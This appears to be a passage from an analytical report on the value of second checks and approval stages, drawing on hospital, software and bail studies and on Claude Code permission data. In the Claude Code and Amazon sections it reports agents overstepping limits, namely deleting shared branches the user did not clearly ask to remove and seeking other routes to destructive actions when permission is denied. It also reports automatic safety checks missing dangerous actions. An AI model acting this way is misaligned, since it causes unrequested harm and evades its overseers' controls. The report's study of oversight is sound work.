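Hiding the first result from the second checker is the simplest way to protect the second check. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments, only people who saw a reliable partner's results reduced their effort. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to identify misrouted trains, and found that independent double-checking was more accurate than checking together. Since everyone worked in pairs, the comparison does not show how much either method improves on one person checking alone. EU law requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, which is consistent with this evidence if the second person does not know the first one's answer.

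Hiding the result is not always enough. It made little difference to pairs in the letter search, who found 70 per cent of targets with independent checks and 67 per cent with primed ones in the last quarter of the session. In the control-room experiments, partners could not see each other's checks but still did less than people working alone. They knew that a partner was doing the same job at the same time and that nobody would assess them individually.

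Individual assessment removed the loss in the 2018 experiments. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), by Conte and Jacobs, also links accountability to greater accuracy and more time spent on a routine error-checking task. But individual assessment is not always necessary. Inspectors in the first letter experiment expected only a team evaluation and still worked as hard as people working alone.

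One reason may be that a second look was obviously useful in the image search, where a person scanning noisy images could be fairly sure of having missed something. In the control room, one diligent person could fully verify a diagnosis by opening two readings, so a partner who did the same added nothing. Cymek notes that people loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel that their contribution is needed. An organisation could use this by asking the second reviewer a different question, such as whether the income records are correct, instead of asking for another general opinion on the same file.

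Second inspectors cut their effort sharply when they had three tasks and only slightly, if at all, when they had one. Cymek suspects that workload explains the difference but notes that the experiments also differed in other ways. In the earlier study, for example, an alert indicated only that a product was defective, while the marks in the letter search showed exactly where to look.

The first checker's reliability has a mixed effect. Cymek reports that Conte and Jacobs found that people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had checked a document before them, but not when that person was less reliable. In another set of studies, second inspectors looked for flaws in images of a copper component. Those who had heard that the first inspector was very experienced found no fewer flaws than the others. Both groups could see that the first inspector had caught only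 66 per cent of the flaws, which apparently influenced them more than the inspector's reputation.

It is reasonable to look less closely when the first judgment is usually good, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. But doing so becomes dangerous if the first checker's reliability changes or varies between kinds of case, as an AI system's can. Most of the conditions that reduced effort in these experiments apply at once to a busy official who sees the output of a usually accurate program and whose own reviews nobody examines.

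Reviewing an AI recommendation may also demand more judgment than these tasks did. In the rail simulation, participants were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. Finding an E or a scratched circuit board resembles matching, but checking whether a recommendation correctly reflects a family's circumstances takes more than that. Catch rates from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how well people would review such recommendations.

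None of these experiments used three checkers. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which social loafing reduces each person's reliability by about 15 per cent as the crew grows. In this calculation, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. That result depends on the assumed levels of reliability and loafing, so it is no reason to expect the same limit in a real approval chain.

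### What the experiments leave out

These experiments measured whether people checked or detected something, but none measured how much a second stage delays the correction. Finding a target in the last image counted as a success, just like finding one in the first. In an office that has limited time to intervene, the later discovery may come too late to be of any use.

Suppose that, in the queueing model of the benefits office, one official catches 40 per cent of wrongful stoppages and two in sequence catch 71 per cent, as in the experiment with independent checks. Payments stop after two hours unless every official has finished reviewing the case and at least one has objected. At nine cases an hour, one official would prevent 34 per cent of wrongful stoppages and two would prevent 42 per cent. At 9.5 cases an hour, one would prevent 25 per cent and two only 19 per cent.

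At the 70 per cent catch rate assumed earlier, the second checker already did more harm than good at nine cases an hour. A second checker can justify a longer delay when individual checkers catch fewer errors, because the first leaves more for the second to find.

The delay also depends on whether the second checker needs the first one's result. A primed check cannot begin until the first check ends, but two independent checkers can receive the case at the same time. The office then waits only for the slower checker, or only until the first objection if one objection immediately stops the payment cut.

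## Added checks in hospitals and software teams

In a laboratory, the researcher decides whether the second checker sees the first result, but checkers at work usually decide this themselves, in whatever time their other duties allow. Children's hospitals around the world have had nurses check medicines in pairs for decades. Mistakes are a particular risk there because many doses depend on the child's weight.

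### Two nurses for one dose

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers noted how the nurses prepared, checked and gave each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared these notes with the patients' records to find errors.

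Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The next table shows what the nurses did.

| Check made when policy required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Judged by the number of double-checks, nurses followed the policy more than 93 per cent of the time, but these double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 would mean that errors were equally likely with and without a double-check. The confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.21, allows for anything from a useful reduction in errors to a moderate increase. It is this wide partly because only 231 doses lacked a full double-check. Only 36 checks were independent, which is far too few to judge how well independent checking works.

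The result is therefore evidence against primed checks as this hospital's nurses made them, not against second checks in general. In Cymek's experiments, pairs of inspectors found more than a single inspector did, even when the second saw the first one's marks. But those second inspectors still had to search each image, whereas a nurse can simply agree with what a colleague has just said.

The policy allowed a single nurse to check the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to double-check 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the double-checked doses (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95) and were potentially less serious.

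The difference between 0.89 and 0.71 could easily be due to chance, because the two intervals overlap so much, so these results do not show that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones do not. The nurses also chose which doses to double-check. If they asked for help with doses that worried them, those doses were riskier than average, and the true benefit is larger than the estimate. If careful nurses asked more often, or nurses asked mainly when the ward was quiet, errors would have been rarer even without the check. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for nurses' doubts about particular doses, because nobody recorded them.

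A voluntary check might still work better because the person checking knows what to look for. A nurse who asks for a second opinion usually has a specific question, such as whether a decimal point is in the right place.

Each double-check of a dose took 6.4 minutes on average, so the 3,332 that nurses made under the policy took about 355 hours. They could have spent that time on independent checks of a smaller number of dangerous drugs.

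Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* that other research on double-checking is mixed and includes few randomised trials. Many studies count a documented second check as success, whether or not the second nurse checked independently. Zhao and colleagues found four studies of ways to get nurses to follow double-checking rules more often, such as training, reminders and barcode audits, and these studies generally reported improvement. But perfect compliance at Westbrook's hospital would have added only 231 double-checks, most of which would probably have been primed like the rest. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to carry them out.

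### How a signature rule leads to primed checks

Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, describe how such checks arise. Sutherland, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in northern England, and the team also used 19 interviews. All three hospitals required a second nurse to check most medicines independently, and two registered nurses had to sign for each dose. Nurses rarely completed an independent check. One nurse described how a colleague would hold up a bottle, name the drug and the amount, and wait for a yes or no. Sutherland and colleagues call this "performative at best".

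A signature proves that a second nurse took part, but not what they did. To check independently, the second nurse has to leave other patients, read the prescription and verify the preparation without guidance. A primed check takes less effort and produces the same signature. Each nurse on these wards looked after between four and eight patients and was constantly interrupted, so primed checks became normal.

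Repetition also made it seem reasonable to skip parts of the check. A nurse who had given a child the same dose for three shifts saw no need to repeat the whole process, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is fair for the prescription, but a nurse could still pick up the wrong bottle on a later shift.

The rules did little to help nurses decide where to concentrate. At one hospital, a single nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler, but a double-check was required if a plastic spacer was attached. An interviewee said managers had refused to drop the requirement for medicines taken by mouth, although the law did not require it. Managers have a reason to keep unnecessary checks, because they may be held responsible for the next error if they remove one, while nobody is held responsible for the hours the checks take.

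One hospital tried to enforce checking with barcode scanners. The printers for patients' wristbands often failed, spilt medicine made labels unreadable, and other staff took the laptops. Nurses overrode the scanner to avoid delaying treatment. The number of overrides alone would not have shown these causes, and anyone who saw only that number might have blamed careless nurses.

Sutherland also saw nurses refer doubtful orders to a doctor, as guidelines required. The doctor, who often had less experience, would then ask the nurse what to do. The doctor had formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but the nurse had the knowledge and in effect made the decision.

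Sutherland and colleagues explain why primed checks arise, but they did not count errors, so their study does not show how much harm results. Their explanation applies well to AI, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" on an AI agent's request leaves the same record whether they studied it for ten minutes or one second.

### A prescribing block that delayed treatment

Hospitals can also make a check hard to ignore. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. Prescribing software usually warns doctors about this combination, but doctors see so many warnings that they dismiss most.

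Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, published in 2010. According to Penn Medicine, the new software blocked an order for the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The control group also had a check, because its clinicians worked under the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

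The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had a desirable response, so the block probably led clinicians to withhold a drug about 85 more times.

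The block was meant to protect patients and worked as a control, but it also created a new hazard by delaying treatment for four patients who needed it at once. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months.

The four delays amount to about one for every 21 additional drugs withheld. The researchers did not report how many bleeds the block prevented, so it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm from these delays. Their main measure also counted a withheld drug as a desired response even if the patient needed it. Some patients, including some people with HIV, need both drugs, and about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive them together.

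The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the block so obviously better that leaving the control group with the old system seemed unethical. Strom concluded that hospitals should test such software as they test medical treatments, because it can have side effects. An approval stage for AI can also have side effects and should be tested too. In Strom's trial a program checked people, whereas in AI oversight people usually check a program, but both kinds of check make the patient or customer wait.

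### Permission to prescribe an antibiotic

Many hospitals require doctors to get permission before prescribing certain antibiotics. The main purpose is to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, so the approver has to consider future patients as well as the current one.

*Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing* (Winters, Thiemann and Brotman, 2010) measured the delay at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., doctors needed approval from an infectious-disease specialist or a pharmacist for ten restricted drugs. At night, they could give the first dose without approval. The study covered 3,251 urgent first doses of restricted and unrestricted drugs over one year. The next table shows how many patients received the drug more than an hour after the order.

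| Drug | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 46.1% (approval needed) | 38.8% (first dose exempt) |
| Unrestricted | 36.4% | 36.6% |

Doses of restricted drugs were late more often by day, when doctors needed approval, than at night, while delays for unrestricted drugs hardly differed. A busier daytime pharmacy should have delayed both kinds of drug, so the approval rule appears to have pushed about 7.5 per cent of urgent restricted doses past the one-hour mark. The difference was similar for delays of more than two hours, which affected 24.0 per cent of restricted doses by day and 16.4 per cent at night.

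An hour matters because guidelines for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, call for antibiotics within that time. The true effect could be larger, since Winters and colleagues left out doses given more than four hours after the order, and intensive-care units did not yet use the ordering system. But more than a third of unrestricted doses were also late, so most of the delay would have remained without the approval step. The researchers had no data on whether patients who received late doses did worse.

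The night exemption also lets doctors avoid the approver by waiting until the evening. LaRosa, Fishman, Lautenbach and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, looked for this "stealth dosing" at another hospital. Restricted drugs made up 57 per cent of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 p.m., compared with 49.9 per cent at all other hours, according to the summary *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*. Doctors were also less likely to continue treatment ordered between 10 and 11 p.m. Among non-surgical patients, 70.8 per cent stayed on the drugs, compared with 84.2 per cent of those whose orders came an hour earlier. For surgical patients, the figures were 60.0 and 98.1 per cent.

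This pattern suggests that some doctors waited for the approver to go home before ordering drugs their patients did not need. Waiting also delays treatment for sick patients, but a study that measures delay from the moment of the order does not count that time. However, doctors at a hospital that later relaxed its overnight rule for two drugs did not hold back their orders until the evening.

Prior approval also has well-documented benefits. Winters and colleagues cite research in which it reduced antibiotic resistance, improved patients' outcomes and taught doctors to choose more suitable drugs. Hospitals that use it have fewer infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. Restrictions have changed prescribing more than education and feedback did, at least over the first six months. Approvers in these programmes often know more about antibiotics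 than the doctor asking, which may be why their approval adds something that a second nurse's signature does not.

Winters and colleagues therefore want doctors to be able to give the first urgent dose without approval, but to need approval to continue. Delaying the first dose can be dangerous, and one dose does little to promote resistance. However, this change can delay later doses instead. At one hospital that let doctors start restricted drugs on a provisional order, treatment had gaps in 24 per cent of the cases in which a specialist's order followed.

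The same arrangement could work for an AI agent whose first step carries little of the risk, but not for one that transfers a company's money in a single payment.

### Outside boards for software changes

Many software companies require a change advisory board to approve important changes to their running systems. The board consists of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. The best-known evidence on these boards comes from *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), the yearly survey by DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations build and release software.

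Almost 1,000 people answered DORA's survey in 2019. They reported how often their organisation released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long restoring service took after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure. DORA used these answers to sort respondents into four performance levels. The 12 per cent in the lowest level typically needed between one and six months to release a change, and said that 46 to 60 per cent of changes failed.

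Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. If half of all respondents worked under such a rule, about 17 per cent of that half would be low performers, compared with 7 per cent of the other half.

This result is partly due to the definition, because waiting for a board lengthens the time a change takes, and that time helps determine who counts as a low performer. The share of changes that fail is a fairer test, since boards exist to reduce it. DORA found no evidence that organisations with formal approval had fewer failures. A 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, which the software company Kosli quotes, reports the same finding from earlier surveys.

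DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes how an approval board could increase risk. When approval is slow, teams release their changes in large batches. A large batch affects more of the system at once, and its faults are harder to trace. If managers respond to the resulting failures by requiring more approvals, the batches grow again. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automatic tests to catch common faults. It recommends that boards focus on coordination and large business decisions.

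The survey cannot prove that boards cause poor performance, because organisations choose whether to have one. A company whose releases keep failing has a reason to set up a board, and DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failures this way. Large companies with old, tightly connected systems may also need more coordination and suffer more failures for reasons unrelated to the board. Boards might even prevent enough failures in risky companies to bring their failure rate down to the average, in which case a survey would find no correlation between boards and failures.

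*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, partly avoids relying on respondents' impressions by analysing records of more than a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019. Of the changes firms classed as major, 3.8 per cent led to an incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes. Boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none during the year.

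A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If only about 4 per cent of major changes cause trouble, a perfect board would approve about 96 per cent. Even a board that rejects nothing may have asked teams to improve or postpone proposals before the vote. The FCA suggests that many boards act more as "flight control", in which case they would help prevent changes from interfering with each other even if they found few faults.

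Like DORA, the FCA found that small, frequent releases go with fewer incidents. It also found that firms whose arrangements for governing changes had been in place for more than a year did better than firms with newer ones. This is some evidence that stable oversight helps, although firms with recent failures are also likely to have recently reorganised.

Evidence about boards that approve software changes applies fairly directly to routine updates of AI products, but less well to the release of a new model whose weights anyone can download. A company can reverse most software changes within hours but cannot recall published weights, so it has more reason to accept a slow review before releasing them.

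### What a trial adds to surveys and records

Strom's trial assigned the block to clinicians at random, so the change in prescribing can be attributed to it. But the trial covered only one pair of drugs at two hospitals, and its results could not have been used to predict how nurses would carry out a signature rule. Westbrook's observers saw how nurses checked medicines in practice, but could not tell whether the doses that were checked would have gone equally well without a check. The study by Winters and colleagues was closer to a trial, because whether doctors needed approval depended on the time of day. DORA's survey covers far more organisations than the other studies but gives the weakest grounds for inferring a cause.

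*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Of the 56 studies without randomisation, 50 found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Study design may explain part of this gap, but the trials may also have tested different alerts. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients, and 7 of those found an improvement.

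Software companies could run the missing trial on approval boards. A firm could randomly assign each major change to an outside board or a reviewer on the team, then compare incidents and waiting times. If the usual incident rate is 3.8 per cent and a board halves it, the firm would need about 1,200 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An average firm in the FCA's sample makes roughly that many major changes a year.

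### When AI tripled the number of code changes

An approval stage can also weaken because more work reaches it, even if its rules stay the same. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are code changes that a developer submits for review. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

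The company reached its goal after ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, meaning a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Combining the human-review shares with the growth in volume gives these rough figures for every 100 changes the company used to handle.

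| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This pattern would arise if each reviewer had time for only a few careful reviews and approved the rest quickly. Some silent approvals, however, may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

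Changes also took longer at first. The slowest tenth of changes with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because it sent more changes around this queue, through AI review and automatic approval, not because reviewers became faster.

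He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that later had to be undone stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. Human reviewers may have caught few serious faults before, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. But these measures miss many defects and service failures, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain, and some of these problems take longer than ten months to appear.

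The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for coding tools, and the researchers describe how review changed without claiming to isolate the cause. Still, the case is closer to AI oversight than the hospital studies are, because by the end about 90 per cent of code changes were labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes may go live without a human reviewer. Otherwise, which changes people examine may depend on the length of the queue, and a risky change to a payment system could go unread while a reviewer comments on the colour of a button.

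## Records of human review in deployed AI systems

People who use an AI system in their own work decide how closely to check it, and the system's logs record many of those decisions. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for Claude Code, and researchers have studied what officials do with a program's recommendations about jobseekers and defendants. These records come from work with real consequences. But people choose when to look closely, and logs seldom show whether they were right to approve something.

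### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic thinks many users approve the prompts by reflex and examine plans more carefully.

There are good reasons to expect this. A plan usually comes before the agent has done much, so rejecting it wastes little work and leaves the whole intervention window open. It also concerns the user's goal, which the user knows better than the agent does. A permission prompt interrupts work in progress and may show a technical command whose effects are hard to judge. If these differences explain the contrast, organisations should ask for approval when an agent chooses its approach, and only rarely for individual actions.

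The figures do not prove this, because a user may reject a plan that is harmless but unsuitable. The rates also don't show how many prompts and plans users review. At these rates, 13 prompts produce about as many refusals as one plan. In a session with one plan and 50 prompts, a user would refuse 1.5 prompts and 0.4 plans on average, so most refusals might still be of prompts.

Approving a plan also leaves open how the agent will carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A careful reviewer could have approved a plan with the same wording. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's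 plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

People who discuss a plan at length may still adopt the agent's preferences. In the trial with 50 specialists in causal analysis, the agent favoured continuing or ending a policy at random, and its preference matched 82 per cent of the specialists' final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Even when people reject many plans, the agent may therefore strongly influence the ones they accept.

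### Rules that skip the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allow every command. Another 43 per cent allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If all these percentages refer to active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the prompts' protection.

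The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off.

A user may write a rule that automatically approves Python commands just because the agent keeps asking before routine tests. The manual approval setting stays on, but a dangerous command can then run through Python without the user being asked. Norman's example of workers propping open locked doors is similar, because the formal safeguard remains but no longer has any effect. The 97 per cent approval rate leaves out commands approved by such rules, since it covers only the prompts that still appear.

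### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with its automatic check in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

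Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of automatically checked sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison was not randomised, because the automatic check was still optional in those months. Users who turned it on may have differed from those who kept manual approval. For instance, people who worked on live systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves, and their sessions would have been riskier under either arrangement.

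Another problem is that the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Across all sessions, the ranking would reverse if automatic sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely as manual ones to be flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of automatic ones. Among 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would then contain serious unintended harm. There is no particular reason to think the flagging rates differed that much, but Anthropic's account gives neither the rates nor the number of sessions.

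The rules that skip prompts may also explain part of the gap. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt, whereas the automatic check ignores the broadest rules and examines the commands they cover. If so, the comparison partly measures the absence of human review and is weaker evidence of how well people review what they see.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its March article, the automatic check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The model that graded the sessions also had to judge whether the user had agreed. If it tended to make the same mistake, it would have recorded some unintended harm as requested, and the automatic check would look better than it was. People could test for this by regrading a sample of sessions without knowing which ones had used the check.

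Anthropic's March article also gives the check's results on known cases. Among 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, it blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or a later review had flagged it, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

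### From approving to interrupting

Users can supervise an agent without approving each step, by watching it and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions, and that this share exceeded 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

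Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. In Baum and Laux's terms, they move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 per cent of turns still ran uninterrupted.

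Part of the increase may come from interruptions replacing refusals. A user who is asked to approve every action can correct the agent by refusing, and has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the agent untrustworthy may have given up long before their 750th session.

Not every interruption is an act of oversight. In 32 per cent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent because they already had the help they needed. An Anthropic model classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

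Monitoring also depends on how long a user has to intervene. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user has to be watching already to interrupt one. One turn in a thousand runs for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch closely for that long. Interrupting late does little harm if someone can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by agents that use its models through other companies' software were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the almost one million actions in its sample, and a late interruption could not have undone them.

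In the same sample, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. These questions involve a person when the agent is unsure, which a fixed schedule of approvals cannot do. But an agent can only ask about doubts it has, so it would not have stopped to ask which branches to delete if it had been confident that it understood the request.

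### Profiling jobseekers in Poland

Officials who work with a program's recommendations have less freedom to change how they supervise it. GISWatch describes the profiling system that Polish job centres used until 2019. Staff interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for.

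The first of the three profiles covered 2 per cent of unemployed people, the second 65 per cent and the third 33 per cent, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

The EDPS found that advisers' working conditions made overrides difficult. But advisers could also influence the score earlier, when they recorded the interview. For one question, they chose the main obstacle to returning to work from 22 set answers. Advisers who chose a different answer could change the score without overriding anything, so an override rate would understate their influence. The list also limited that influence, because advisers could not record an obstacle missing from it.

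In the Polish government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These answers show that the people in charge of checking a system can widely doubt it while having the power to correct only one case at a time, though they don't measure how often the profiles were wrong. Many unemployed people complained, and the Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap it.

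The case suggests that reviewers of AI systems need a way to report that a whole system is faulty, as well as the power to change individual results. Without one, an adviser who notices a recurring mistake has to correct it each week.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Even when officials are free to override a recommendation, their overrides may make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial.

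The quality of these overrides is hard to measure because, when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if free. Angelova and colleagues therefore developed quasi-experimental methods, which estimate the missing outcomes from naturally occurring differences between cases.

In one study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than choosing at random which recommendations to overturn. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

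These judges had functional oversight, because their decisions changed what happened to defendants. But most judges in the bail cases would have done better to leave the algorithm's recommendation alone. The study therefore shows that people can change outcomes without improving them, and that organisations that encourage more overrides may get worse decisions. In the last ten cases of the heart-sound trial, by contrast, every override was correct because the AI system was always wrong.

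One response is to end overrides, but that would also lose the contribution of the judges who improved on the algorithm. Another is to allow overrides only by people with a good record. In the practitioner newsletter *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, behavioralengineer supports the second option and recommends assigning high-stakes reviews partly by reviewers' demonstrated quality.

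An organisation would need many cases to do this fairly. Suppose 100 reviewers have no skill, and each override has an even chance of being right. After 20 overrides each, about six reviewers would have been right at least 14 times by luck and would look like experts. The organisation would also have to learn how each case turned out, which is difficult because some overrides prevent the outcome from being observed. A judge also has duties besides prediction, such as hearing the defendant, that a record of accurate overrides does not measure.

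Recommendations may also influence judges by changing the personal consequences of their decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright finds the results consistent with this explanation. For example, a judge may face less blame for releasing a defendant who commits a crime if the algorithm also favoured release. More time or better information would not remove this influence, because a judge who understands the case well may still prefer the choice that is safer for the judge.

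### Whether to remove approvals or redesign them

Some engineers conclude from experience with AI agents that companies should ask people for fewer approvals. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. Brandwine compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real emergency.

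Amazon relies instead on several layers of automatic limits. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the company generates narrower permissions for each task. Logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf, and the person who deployed the agent remains responsible for any damage. Brandwine does not consider these measures foolproof.

Automatic limits are also useful because agents can be persistent. Brandwine describes agents that become fixed on one destructive solution, such as deleting a database and recreating it, and that look for another route when they lack permission. If such an agent makes five requests and a reviewer has an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing each, the reviewer has only a 17 per cent chance of refusing all five. A limit that makes the database impossible to delete remains effective however many times the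 agent tries, provided it covers every route.

Responsibility without approval is fair only if the person who deploys an agent can really control its permissions. Otherwise that person becomes what legal scholars call a "liability sponge". According to The Next Web, IBM similarly criticizes human-in-the-loop approval as "liability laundering" and wants people to be accountable at every stage of development.

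Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed an agent's inaccurate advice from an outdated internal page. The extra reviews do not necessarily contradict Brandwine, because a senior engineer who reads a finished change has a different task from a user who approves hundreds of separate commands, and may know that the internal page is out of date.

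Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approvals work badly but want to redesign them around human attention. They argue that because agents are built to be flexible, developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so people still have to judge some actions as they happen. They also warn that people who stop doing a task lose the skill to judge it. They add that if a developer treats approvals as evidence of success during training, tired reviewers may teach the system to produce plans that sound confident and are easy to skim.

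Their proposals include deciding in advance which actions need a person, letting the agent finish a unit of work before someone reviews the whole, and having programs check whatever requires no judgment. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers should also not benefit from approval, which is hard to ensure when programmers supervise their own agents.

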